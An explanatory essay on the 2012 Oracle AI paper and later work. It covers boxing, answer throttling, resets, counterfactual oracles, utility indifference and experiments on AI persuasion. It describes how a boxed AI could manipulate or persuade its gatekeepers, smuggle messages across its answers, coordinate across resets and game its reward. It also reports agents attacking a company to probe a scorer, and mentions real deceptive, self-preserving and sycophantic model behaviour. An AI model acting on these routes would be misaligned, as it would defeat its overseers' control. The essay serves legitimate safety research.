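# "Thinking Inside the Box": Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on Oracle AI

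## The paper's question and what it means by an Oracle AI

An Oracle AI, or oracle, is an artificial intelligence whose only way of acting on the world is to answer questions. People worried about very capable machines have often proposed building an oracle as a compromise that keeps the intelligence but removes the freedom to act. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) asked whether an oracle could be safe where the same intelligence, free to act, would be unsafe. Their peer-reviewed article appeared in *Minds and Machines*, volume 22, issue 4, pages 299 to 324. The University of Oxford's repository lists it as *Thinking inside the box: using and controlling an Oracle AI*.

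Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded in 2005. Sandberg (2024) recounts in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute made AI safety a major focus around 2011, the year it hired Armstrong. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, according to its statement, quoted by 404 Media in *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*.

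### Why a superintelligence would be dangerous

The argument assumes little beyond the possibility of very capable machines. In a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong points out that the human brain evolved under limits, such as the food supply and the width of the birth canal, that do not apply to a computer. Software also runs faster on faster hardware, and once one copy has learned a skill, every later copy has it. Armstrong takes no position on how likely such a machine is, and it is enough for him that nobody has shown it to be impossible.

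"Thinking Inside the Box" defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, so a superintelligence is an AI much better than humans at achieving its goals. The definition doesn't require consciousness, malice or wisdom. Such an AI would be more powerful than us, so where its goals conflict with ours, we should expect its goals to prevail.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom see no guarantee that a mind this capable would work out what is right and do it. They rely on what philosophers of AI now call the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and motivation vary independently, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal.

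Most possible goals also leave no room for humans. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, which the paper cites from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. An AI that cares only about the number of paperclips is not hostile to people, but people use land, energy and metal that could be used to make paperclips. In a note, *Thinking Inside the Box* argues more generally that humans want survival, autonomy, pleasure, challenge, company and much else, each to some extent, and that a motivation picked at random would completely disregard at least half of these.

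Nobody picks an AI's motivation at random, and the argument looks weakest here. It depends on designers getting the goals wrong without noticing. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) now gives a more concrete account of how that could happen, tracing the danger to training. A system that learns to imitate human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and further training that rewards answers for pleasing an evaluator favours answers that steer people. The paper also cites a growing number of documented cases of deceptive and self-preserving behaviour in existing systems. This shows that an AI can acquire unwanted goals without anyone choosing them, which is the part of the premise that matters for an oracle, though it doesn't show that most goals are lethal.

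### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Armstrong's companion paper describes the oracle in physical terms, as a confined AI that has no manipulators and that people can reach only through text messages. Confining an AI so that it can affect the world only through a chosen output channel is called boxing, and an oracle is also called an "AI-in-a-box."

An oracle differs from two other kinds of AI, genies and sovereigns. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues its own goals independently, possibly over a very long time. In the case of malaria, an oracle would describe a vaccine when asked, while a genie would make and distribute the vaccine when told to. A sovereign with the goal of reducing disease would decide for itself to tackle malaria next.

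Bostrom returned to these categories in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, summarises his discussion. He counts a pocket calculator as an oracle, and a superhuman one within its narrow field. He thinks there is little difference between a genie and a sovereign. He also holds that each type could more or less emulate the others; an oracle, for example, could be asked for the blueprints of a genie. On this view, the types differ mainly in how people might control them, since they could ultimately bring about almost the same things.

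Yudkowsky, quoted in the same notes, argues that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals in order to decide how to think. It has to choose what information to gather and how to find one good answer among all the possible strings of text, which at a superhuman level is a demanding search towards a target. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly classes a question-answering language model in a persistent world as an agent whose actions are pieces of text, though it has less control over its surroundings than a robot and a narrower channel to them.

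Bengio and colleagues disagree, at least about what is possible. They distinguish predicting what agents will do from being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence events, and they want to train a system that only predicts. They read the 2012 paper as part of a line of work on containing a superintelligence after it has fully formed, whereas they hope to prevent preferences from forming at all. So far their proposal is a set of requirements and a conditional proof, and nobody has built the full system. The two groups differ on whether a system that searches hard for good answers will also develop preferences about what happens after someone reads them. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom plan for the case where it does, which seems right, since an oracle without such preferences would need few of their precautions.

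An oracle can also do harm through text alone. Each reply to a person gives it a chance at social engineering, which means manipulating people instead of machines to get what one wants.

### The machine the paper assumes

Nobody knew in 2012 how a superintelligence would work, so Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assume as little as they can about its design. They assume the oracle runs on a bounded physical substrate, such as a computer in a room, so it can be physically confined. Its operators can shut it down and restart it without damage, so they can easily interrupt it or return it to an earlier state. Its background information sits in a separate read-only store that they can attach and detach, which gives them some control over what information it has and stops it from leaving notes for itself there. This last assumption fits today's language models badly, because training spreads facts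 and skills through the same numerical weights, so no one can simply detach the facts.

Where the inner workings matter, the paper divides the oracle into an intelligence module and a utility function. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible world a number, and the AI maximises the expected value of that number. Write *a* for an answer the oracle could give, *w* for a way the world could turn out, and *U(w)* for the number that the utility function gives to that world. The value of an answer is then

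EU(*a*) = Σ P(*w* | *a*) · *U(w)*,

where the sum runs over all the possible worlds. The intelligence module estimates the probabilities and searches for the answer with the highest total. The utility function settles what counts as a high total. Making the machine more intelligent improves the estimates and the search and leaves *U* alone, which is the independence of intelligence and motivation again, in symbols.

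The formula also shows why an oracle might be dangerous even if it never leaves its box. Giving an answer is an action, and the probabilities in the sum depend on it. If *U* depends on anything that happens after a person reads the answer, the oracle will choose the answer whose consequences score highest under *U*, and it will tell the truth only when that answer happens to be true. The obvious fix is for the utility function to reward the quality of the answer itself. The designers then need an accuracy metric, a standard for judging whether an oracle's answers are true and informative.

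### Why accuracy is hard to define

An oracle's answers must be useful as well as true. If someone asked who will win an election, the oracle could truthfully list the positions of all the atoms in the country on the day after the vote. The list would contain the result but would be useless.

So the metric must also reward simplicity, and the designers must decide how much. If they put too much weight on truth, the oracle's best reply is "undetermined", which is hard to fault before the votes are counted but tells the asker nothing. Too much weight on simplicity produces a bare yes or no. If the incumbent has a 55 per cent chance of winning, "Yes, the incumbent will win" is short and clear, but it will badly mislead an asker who takes it at face value. No single balance is correct, because an answer that informs a pollster may mean nothing to a voter, and a level of detail that is useful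 for a drug dose would be absurd for a weather forecast.

A metric that scored answers properly would have to reflect who is asking, what they already know and what they meant. The paper calls a problem this hard "AI-complete". Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete problems in computing, where a fast method for solving any one would yield a fast method for a whole large class. A problem is AI-complete if an AI able to solve it could reasonably be expected to solve all the other major problems in the field as well. This makes the task of an oracle's designers nearly circular, because to write down the standard the AI must meet, they would already need something that understands people as well as the AI is supposed to.

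Today's chatbots do not answer election questions with lists of atoms, so the example has aged in this respect. Developers trained models on human text and then on human ratings, without ever writing down a definition of an informative answer, and the models learned a workable sense of what people want to hear. This avoids the problem of writing a metric, but it lets an answer's effect on the asker count, which the accuracy metric was meant to prevent. Bengio and colleagues give sycophancy, the habit of telling users what will please them, as a present-day example of misalignment, and they blame training that rewards answers for their effect on the people rating them.

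*Thinking Inside the Box* offers a partial remedy, which is to ask yes-or-no questions and have the oracle report a probability. "Will the incumbent win?" gets the reply 0.55. This fixes the form of the answer in advance, so there is no longer any balance to strike between detail and brevity. It also makes a simple score possible. Forecasters often use a quadratic penalty: with a reported probability *p*, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not. An oracle that really estimates the chance at *q* expects a penalty of

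*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*².

The derivative of this with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the penalty is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The oracle does best by reporting its actual estimate, and nobody has to judge whether the answer was informative.

The remedy is only partial. Many useful questions, such as "how would you build this?", have no yes-or-no form or break down into thousands of smaller ones. Someone still has to word the question so that the oracle and the asker mean the same thing by it. And the designers can apply the penalty only when they eventually learn the outcome. Bengio and colleagues have developed the format much further than the 2012 paper did. Their predictor assigns probabilities to true-or-false statements in ordinary language, and the code around it can withhold an answer when the predicted risk of harm is too high. Their training data also separate what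 people have claimed from what is true, so that the predictor answers questions about the world by estimating the facts rather than imitating what people say about them.

A stranger difficulty remains, because announcing a probability can change it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her company is to succeed. Her investors will read the reply, and their money and everyone's effort depend on it. An answer *p* is self-consistent if it still holds after the announcement:

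P(success | the oracle answers *p*) = *p*.

In Heitzig's example, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 all pass this test, though 0.8 does so only precariously. Penalizing inaccuracy does not settle which one the oracle should give, since each would be correct once given. The choice determines what happens to the company, and a capable system might learn to manipulate any rule for making it.

Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a range. For simple questions, and assuming that reactions rise with the numbers announced, one end of the range is the chance of success if the oracle said nothing. The other is the value reached by asking repeatedly until the answer stopped changing. If silence would leave the founder at 0.3 and repeated asking would lead down to 0.1, the oracle would report "between 0.1 and 0.3". This leaves out 0.9, which would also have come true if announced. Heitzig has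 a variant that includes every self-consistent value, but here the range would be at least 0.1 to 0.9, which would tell the founder little more than "undetermined". Even with ranges, there is still a tension between giving a faultless answer and giving a useful one.

### Three families of control

The paper sorts the ways of making an oracle safe into three families:

- Capability control limits what the AI can do, know or say, whatever it wants; boxing is its most basic form.
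- Motivational control shapes what the AI wants, so that it has no reason to cause harm; complete success would produce a Friendly AI, one whose goals keep it from harming humans even when it is free to act.
- Checks and balances, the paper's name for methods that try to catch an oracle misbehaving, include testing a random sample of its answers.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that an oracle might in general be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

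## The case for isolating the oracle and limiting its questions

The most direct way to control an oracle is to lock it up. Its builders could put the computer in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and bury the cage in a concrete bunker. They could fill the cage with inert gas and keep out anything with moving parts, so that the oracle has nothing to build with. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* adds the option of surrounding the cage with high explosives that a human gatekeeper could set off.

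These measures are crude on purpose, because Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom hold that "dumb" barriers work better than clever ones. A superintelligence might find a flaw that the designers missed in the software of an advanced electronic lock, but a wall has no software to exploit, and a machine without limbs cannot break it down.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom call physical isolation reasonably easy. The engineering probably is, but people still have to carry it out. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had reached real organisations' systems during evaluations in which a misconfiguration had left internet access open. Those models were agents with tools, not oracles, and a computer with no network connection could not have done the same. The disclosure still counts against "reasonably easy", because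 the people in charge were mistaken about their own set-up and an oracle's keepers could make the same kind of mistake.

Boxing is still worthwhile because a secure box removes the many physical escape routes that an AI controlling a factory would have. The oracle could then escape only through its answers and the people who read them.

### People as the weak point

Some of the danger from people exists even if the oracle isn't plotting anything. Operators make mistakes, and they make more when they hurry. Rivalry between projects makes them hurry, because every precaution takes time and a team that fears coming second has a reason to skip some.

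An oracle with goals of its own could also deliberately manipulate its keepers. A thought experiment in the companion paper puts the reader in the oracle's place, aided by a committee of very persuasive people thinking at high speed. Most people can think of three or four ways to talk or trick their way out, and a superintelligence would think of those and better ones. Choosing honest keepers is only a partial safeguard, because someone who would refuse a bribe might still open the box for an oracle that promised to end hunger and disease. In role-plays over text, Yudkowsky played the boxed AI and talked three of five gatekeepers into letting him out, though he kept the transcripts private.

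The oracle may not need to ask for release. However strong its physical isolation, it could still supply a brilliant design with a hidden fault that serves its own ends, or make itself so useful to the economy that nobody dares switch it off.

### Limits on the answers

Operators can slow manipulation by throttling the oracle, which means restricting how much it can output. A strict version allows only "yes", "no" and "undetermined". A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information, so each answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which is too little to contain a speech.

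The limit weakens as answers accumulate. If an oracle answered 20 questions in this format, there would be 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences of answers. A sequence could carry up to 31.7 bits, enough to give a different label to nearly half the people alive. To use the sequence as a code, though, the oracle would have to answer some questions untruthfully, and random checking might catch it. More precise answers use up the allowance faster. A probability to three decimal places has about a thousand possible values, so it carries about ten bits, more than six of the three-way answers, although operators may then need fewer follow-up questions.

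Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned throttling into a design. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape, and that at least one of its possible outputs would eventually free it. The designers estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. If the estimate is right, the oracle cannot send a message that would free it, however much it wants to escape.

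Nobody knows how long the shortest dangerous message is, so cautious designers would set a very low limit on the length of an answer and then be tempted to work around it. Suppose they trust messages of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs ten. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this is safe only if people can check and reward the first half before they start the second oracle. Otherwise each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message, and both halves would look harmless. The same thing can happen with one oracle that answers many questions, if it optimizes for more than the reward for its next answer.

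Even if the length of the oracle's answers were perfectly limited, their content could still do damage. If a government asks whether its neighbour is about to attack, a one-word answer could start a war. The oracle can steer events the way it prefers just by choosing its answers, without smuggling anything out, and questions about policy will give it many chances to do so.

Honest answers can move events too. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated a market in which a company's profit is 70 per cent of what it would have been without a prediction, plus 60 per cent of whatever the oracle predicts. Take a company that would have made 6. A public prediction *p* comes true only if

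*p* = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6*p*,

which gives *p* = 10.5. In that market an oracle scored on the accuracy of its public forecasts would do best to announce 10.5, and it would be right, having added 4.5 to the profit with one number. Unlike Heitzig's example of the founder, this case has a single self-consistent answer, so the oracle has no room to choose.

For throttled oracles, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. They think the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by predicting it, as it might with a share price.

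Operators could also limit the information they give the oracle, on the theory that an oracle that knows less is worse at manipulating people. According to the companion paper, this would probably achieve little. A request for a vaccine against a particular virus reveals that the virus matters to us, that we have no vaccine, and roughly how advanced our biology is. A superintelligence would draw many more inferences than its operators could foresee, so they could not know how much they had revealed.

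### Resets and virtual worlds

The companion paper is more favorable to resetting. After each answer, the operators restore the oracle to an earlier saved state, so that it forgets who asked, how they reacted and whatever it was planning. This prevents the oracle from building trust over many helpful answers and then exploiting it, at least if the plan depends on memory.

Erasing an oracle's memory between conversations does not prevent every campaign of manipulation. Each restored copy starts with the same goals and the same intelligence, and if those goals concern the world outside the box, a copy has a reason to help later copies. It can work out what an earlier copy would probably have said and what a later one will probably do, much as two people who lose each other in a town may both go to the station. Updates to the oracle's background information can also carry messages, since news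 reports would describe what people did with its previous advice. Resetting works best on an oracle that cares only about its current answer, but erasing its memory does not make it care only about that.

Virtual worlds are meant to leave the oracle unsure where it is. The operators run it on a simulated computer inside another simulated computer, perhaps several layers deep. An oracle that breaks out of one layer may only reach the next one, where the operators can see what it has done and shut it down. If it suspects this, it has a reason to behave well even in a layer that looks real.

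Whether the deception could work depends on the questions. An oracle that designs heat-resistant alloys needs physics and chemistry, and its keepers might manage to build a consistent world out of those. But if it advises on elections or pandemics, it also needs to know how people live, what they believe and how their institutions work. Its keepers would have to either give it facts about the real society or invent a whole one without any mistake that a superintelligence could notice. Virtual worlds therefore offer the most protection for technical questions, which already carry less risk of social manipulation.

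Another danger is that an oracle, to predict what some other AI would do, might simulate that AI in enough detail to create a working copy of it. The copy would have its own goals, and the care taken over the oracle's motives would not extend to them. If it were clever enough, it might influence the oracle's answer or take the oracle over. The box would still contain the oracle, but the copy could affect the outside world through the oracle's answers. Even harmless-sounding questions about the distant future carry this risk, because an accurate forecast may have to include the powerful AIs built by then.

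### Rules for asking

The people questioning the oracle need rules as well. *Thinking Inside the Box* advises against long conversations, because each exchange shows the oracle how a person reacts and gives it another chance to adjust its approach. But an oracle that cannot ask what the questioner meant is more likely to answer the wrong question, and it is already hard to write a metric for accuracy.

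The paper also favors asking the oracle for predictions over asking it to solve problems. Operators might ask, "If we give bed nets to every village in this district, how many people will die of malaria next year?" The oracle then only estimates the result of a plan that humans have chosen. If they ask instead how to end malaria, the oracle searches every plan it can think of and selects one by its own standard, which gives an oracle with bad motives far more opportunity to influence the answer. Operators can also build a record of the oracle's accuracy by comparing its predictions with what happens, in this case the number of deaths next year.

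When people do ask for solutions, they should ask for specific ones that they can check and reverse. Suppose they want to improve construction. Asking "How can we build cities faster?" could produce a plan involving law, finance and politics that nobody could fully check beforehand and that might be impossible to undo. "Design a bulldozer that burns less fuel" is a much better request. Engineers can check the drawings, build one bulldozer, measure its fuel use and scrap it if something looks wrong. They should still insist on parts they understand, since a sealed control unit could hide a fault.

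Some good answers are hard to recognise even after acting on them. If an oracle names the most promising of 50 research projects and a funder backs it, the project's success doesn't show that the other 49 would have done worse. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding another project picked at random, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does. The result of one comparison would depend mostly on luck, so the funder would need to run many.

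The remaining rules guard against misuse by the people who control the oracle. Publishing the list of questions lets outsiders see what a team wants to know, and makes it harder for an insider to slip in a question about how to get rich or seize power. Requiring a nine-tenths vote stops a small group from deciding alone, because a little over a tenth of the voters can block a decision. The vote offers less protection if the oracle has persuaded nearly everyone. Publishing the questions also lets rivals learn what a team is working on, which could make the rivalry worse.

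### Testing the ban on conversation

The ban on long conversations rests on the assumption that talking with a machine changes minds more than reading one answer from it does. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) have since tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking with a model instructed to persuade them. Others only read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model. Conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions 2.94 percentage points further than the message did, which made it 41 per cent more persuasive. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points, or 52 per cent.

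Conversation does add to the effect, but these figures imply that the written message alone moved opinions by about seven points, or about two-thirds as much as the message and conversation together. An oracle limited to one persuasive written answer therefore keeps most of its influence.

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, found no significant difference. In their Hebrew-language experiment, 200 participants answered five yes-or-no policy questions before and after either chatting on Telegram or reading prepared paragraphs. People who chatted with a GPT-4 bot changed 19.2 per cent of their answers, and people who read a bot's paragraphs changed 18.4 per cent. The experiment had only 50 people in each condition and compared only yes-or-no answers, so it could easily have missed an effect of the size Hackenburg and colleagues measured. It also had no group that answered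 the questions twice without chatting or reading in between, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with persuasion. The bot also kept its messages short, and later evidence suggests that length matters a great deal.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters. Their four preregistered experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters picked the issues, prepared for weeks and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them later returned for about eight hours of coaching, with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. The AI was still more persuasive, but its lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed.

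| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay before replying | Shift in opinion compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points less |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points less |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points less |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

This experiment is close to a direct test of throttling, although its limits were far looser than allowing only "yes", "no" and "undetermined". The unrestricted AI moved opinions by about 13.9 points. Shortening its messages by four-fifths and slowing it down reduced that effect by only about 30 per cent, which left it as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it cannot show which mattered more.

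The restricted AI's conversations had almost as many turns as the unrestricted one's, but it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted very well how far opinions moved. The advantage of dialogue over a 200-word message in the 2025 experiments may therefore come largely from the extra material, so a ban on conversation that still allowed a 20-page answer might achieve little. Tailoring mattered much less. The companion paper warns of an oracle that finds each person's weaknesses, but in the 2025 experiments giving the models personal information added only 0.43 points on average. These experiments can't rule out that a superintelligence would be far better at tailoring.

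These results support the rule about checkable answers. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people who had heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. So an oracle's keepers should not expect to recognize a false answer from how it reads.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a boxed oracle. The models had instructions to persuade, whereas an oracle would try only if its own goals gave it a reason. The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, and trained gatekeepers who know what they are guarding should be harder to persuade. But the models were far from superintelligent, so an oracle might be more persuasive than they were.

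Most of the effect on opinions also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But talking with an AI can also affect what people do immediately. In one of the 2026 experiments, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more than a comparison group, while those who had talked with professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) gave participants a choice of five books, one of them sponsored. In the most effective of their five conditions, 61 per cent took the sponsored book, compared with the 20 per cent expected from random choice. A waiting period between reading an answer and acting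 on it would be a simple safeguard to add to the paper's rules, since a gatekeeper who opens the box during a conversation cannot undo that once the argument loses its effect.

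## The case for shaping the oracle's motives and checking its answers

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that confinement isn't enough, so they would prefer an oracle with no wish to do harm, whatever its opportunities. They compare a superintelligent oracle to a crime boss in prison. Prison holds petty criminals better than crime bosses, because a boss can go on giving orders through visitors and bribed guards. An oracle can similarly act through the people who ask it questions.

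In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong expects further research to gain the most in the area of motivation. He thinks people already have a good idea of how to confine a machine, and that checks on its answers are "probably too uncertain to rely on". He calls the task of designing motives "reverse ethics", because the designers know roughly how they want the oracle to behave and have to find motives that would produce that behaviour. They also have to confirm that the oracle has those motives. Training an AI to behave safely is easier than writing a formula for safe behaviour, but a written formula is much easier to inspect.

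### Writing rules

The most natural approach is to program the oracle with a rule such as "stay in the box", but the terms are hard to define. "The oracle" can't mean only the program on one particular computer, because an exact copy running elsewhere would also be an escape. So would a slightly altered copy, or a set of harmless-looking programs that together behaved as the oracle does. "Staying in" is also hard to define, because the computer's waste heat and a laser beam are both, in physical terms, energy crossing a boundary, but the heat does no damage while the laser could cut through the wall.

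Time needs a definition as well. In Armstrong's admittedly trivial example, a rule lets an oracle painlessly kill someone who would die within a microsecond anyway, if some good comes of it. If the oracle could redefine its units so that a thousand years counted as a microsecond, the rule would apply to everyone alive. A more ordinary rule, such as a one-hour limit on working out an answer, also depends on how the oracle measures time. Armstrong thinks that defining space and time would make many other rules easier to write, though still not easy.

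Even careful definitions might fail as the oracle learns more. Suppose the designers describe the box in terms of electrons and other particles, and the oracle then discovers a better theory of physics in which electrons do not really exist. It could conclude that its rules refer to nothing and no longer bind it. People handle such changes without much trouble. Physicists once thought heat was a fluid, and when they abandoned that theory they kept the word "heat" because they still needed to talk about warm and cold things. An oracle that follows only the written definition has no such purpose to guide it in reinterpreting the definition.

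### Training by reward

Designers could instead let the oracle learn these concepts through reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries things out and receives rewards for the behaviour its trainers want. The oracle might learn about time from a ticking clock, and about spatial limits by controlling a body in a room. Concepts learned this way are less likely to fail when the oracle's understanding of physics changes, because they don't depend on an exact definition. If the oracle has understood what its trainers meant, it will also follow the spirit of a restriction and ignore loopholes in the wording.

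But nobody can be sure which idea the oracle has learned. After thousands of rewards for staying in the box, it might have learned to stay there always or only while people are training it, since both would have earned the same rewards. Armstrong sees the greatest danger when training ends and the oracle starts its real work, which is also when the difference would first show.

Training of this kind also teaches the oracle social engineering, because the rewards come from people. *Thinking Inside the Box* adds that an oracle that values reward may try to seize control of the reward itself. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, they seem to have done so mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

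### Changing the utility function

The most ambitious approach is to write a utility function that makes the oracle safe. Armstrong thinks that this would be nearly as hard for an oracle as for an unrestricted AI, and that anyone who managed it could probably build a Friendly AI and do without the box. He hopes instead for partial changes that make a flawed utility function less dangerous.

One such change is a heavy discount on the future, so that the oracle loses interest in long plans. If the value of a result halves with each day of delay, a result 30 days away counts for about a billionth of its full value, and slowly winning someone's trust is hardly worth the effort. But a plan that succeeds within an hour keeps 97 per cent of its value, and a superintelligence may not need longer than that. The oracle would also discount future harm, so even one with some concern for people would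 see little wrong with a drug that cured them today and killed them next year.

Calculated indifference is a more precise method, which stops the AI from caring whether one chosen event happens. Armstrong (2010) introduced it in *Utility indifference* with the example of a person who sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. This would hardly stop a superintelligence, which would just have to deal with the explosives or the person first. If the AI did not care whether the explosives went off, it would have no reason to interfere with them. The designers can't just give destruction the same utility as a successful betrayal, because they don't know how much the AI values betrayal. If they knew, they would set that value to zero and wouldn't need explosives.

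Armstrong's method works without that knowledge. Let *X* be a random event that comes out as 1 or 0, and consider all the possible worlds that share the same history up to *X*. Call those where *X* = 1 *E*₁ and those where *X* = 0 *E*₀, and write *U*(*E*₁) and *U*(*E*₀) for the average utility of each group, weighted by probability. The new utility function *v* leaves the old one, *u*, alone except in the worlds where *X* = 1. There it becomes

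*v*(*w*) = *u*(*w*) − *U*(*E*₁) + *U*(*E*₀).

The average of *v* over *E*₁ is then *U*(*E*₁) − *U*(*E*₁) + *U*(*E*₀), which equals *U*(*E*₀). Both outcomes are now worth the same on average, so the AI gains nothing by making either more likely.

An objection in *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, an online discussion of the idea, shows how much the condition about shared history matters. An agent that is indifferent to its own death buys a lottery ticket that gains 99 with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise loses 1, so the ticket is worth nothing on average. The agent also arranges for explosives to kill it if it loses. It then survives only in worlds where it has won, and if death is worth as much as survival, the plan seems to be worth 99. The reply, which the objector accepted, was that *X* has to be one specific random event, here the one that sets off the explosives.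 That event comes after the draw, when the ticket has already lost, so the formula compares a losing world in which the agent dies with a losing world in which it lives, and both are worth −1.

Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement for *X*, partly because nobody can predict the outcome. If the AI worked out in advance that *X* = 0 was impossible, *U*(*E*₀) would be an average over no worlds, which means dividing zero by zero.

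Another participant in the discussion pointed out that people might have ways of stopping the AI other than the explosives, so it would go on pretending to cooperate until it could defeat all of them. The reply was that indifference might indeed make little difference in that case, but that it could be applied to oracles. The operators would send each answer through a channel with a tiny chance of erasing it before anyone reads it, and make the oracle indifferent to whether that happens.

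### A worked example

Suppose an honest answer is worth 4 to the oracle if someone reads it and 3 if the channel erases it. A manipulative answer is worth 10 if read, because the reader then does what the oracle wants, and 3 if erased. The oracle chooses its answer before the erasure, so the two answers belong to different histories and the formula applies to each separately. The designers can adjust the values in the worlds where the answer is read to match those in the worlds where it is erased, or the reverse.

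| Answer | Original value if read | Original value if erased | Value after adjusting the read worlds | Value after adjusting the erased worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4 | 3 | 4 − 4 + 3 = 3 | 3 − 3 + 4 = 4 |
| Manipulative | 10 | 3 | 10 − 10 + 3 = 3 | 3 − 3 + 10 = 10 |

If the designers adjust the read worlds, both answers are worth 3 and manipulation gains nothing, but if they adjust the erased worlds, the manipulative answer is still worth 10 against 4. The oracle is indifferent to being read in both cases, so that indifference is not enough to prevent manipulation. The value of an answer has to come from the worlds where nobody reads it. Designers who swapped the two labels would get an oracle that passed a test for indifference and still manipulated them.

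Even the correct version only makes honest and manipulative answers worth the same, so the oracle has no reason to be honest. To give it one, the designers have to reward accuracy when nobody reads the answer. If an erased manipulative answer were worth 1 instead of 3, the oracle would get 3 for honesty and 1 for manipulation.

Armstrong and O'Rourke build this into what they call the counterfactual oracle. Usually, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero and only then read its answer. Occasionally, the channel hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. This can be rare. If the channel hides one answer in a thousand, the expected reward for every possible answer is divided by a thousand, and the most accurate answer still has the highest expected reward.

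The drawback is that such an oracle describes a world in which nobody has read its answer. In the simulated market where predictions raise profits, it would forecast a profit of 6 for a company that would have made 6 without a forecast, but the company makes 7.8 once people read the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network on 26 fictional companies in this market, and its error fell to zero for the erased forecasts but not for the published ones. This hardly matters for a warning, because a government wants to know how many people a flood would kill if nobody acted, even if its response then makes the forecast wrong.

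The design also restricts what operators can usefully ask. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone would test the treatment after an erasure, since otherwise the automatic system has no result to score the answer against. After an erasure, the operators must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might foresee this and describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. They would be most tempted to break this rule when the question was urgent.

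### Whether indifference would last

An AI that can improve itself may also rewrite its utility function. *Thinking Inside the Box* treats calculated indifference as stable under such changes, since the AI has nothing to gain by dropping it. Armstrong was more cautious in 2010. He expected an indifferent AI to replace its utility function only with another indifferent one, but he noted that another agent might threaten to destroy indifferent AIs, which would give the AI a reason to stop being one. The AI might also place more value on betrayal in worlds where *X* never happens, and the formula doesn't affect those worlds. The earlier caution seems wiser, because the argument for stability assumes that nobody else is trying to influence the AI.

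Some participants in the discussion doubted that anyone could apply the formula. They argued that if the designers know the utility function, they can simply check whether it favours good outcomes, and if they don't know it, they can't adjust it. This goes too far, because people can know a function without being able to foresee what a superintelligence would do to maximise it. The objection is much stronger against today's language models, in which nobody can point to a separate utility function. The counterfactual oracle partly avoids the problem, because its designers only have to change the reward. But they then rely on the oracle to care only about that reward, and training by reward leaves that uncertain.

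An alternative from the same discussion is to change the AI's beliefs instead of its values. An oracle certain that nobody would read its answers would choose the same answers as an indifferent one. But when it learned that someone had read one, it would have to accept that something it had thought impossible had happened, and it might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs.

### Checking a sample of answers

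Operators who are unsure of an oracle's motives can still check what it tells them. Armstrong suggests asking only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, and then thoroughly testing about a thousand of the answers. The operators should pick these at random after the oracle has answered, so it cannot know which ones they will test.

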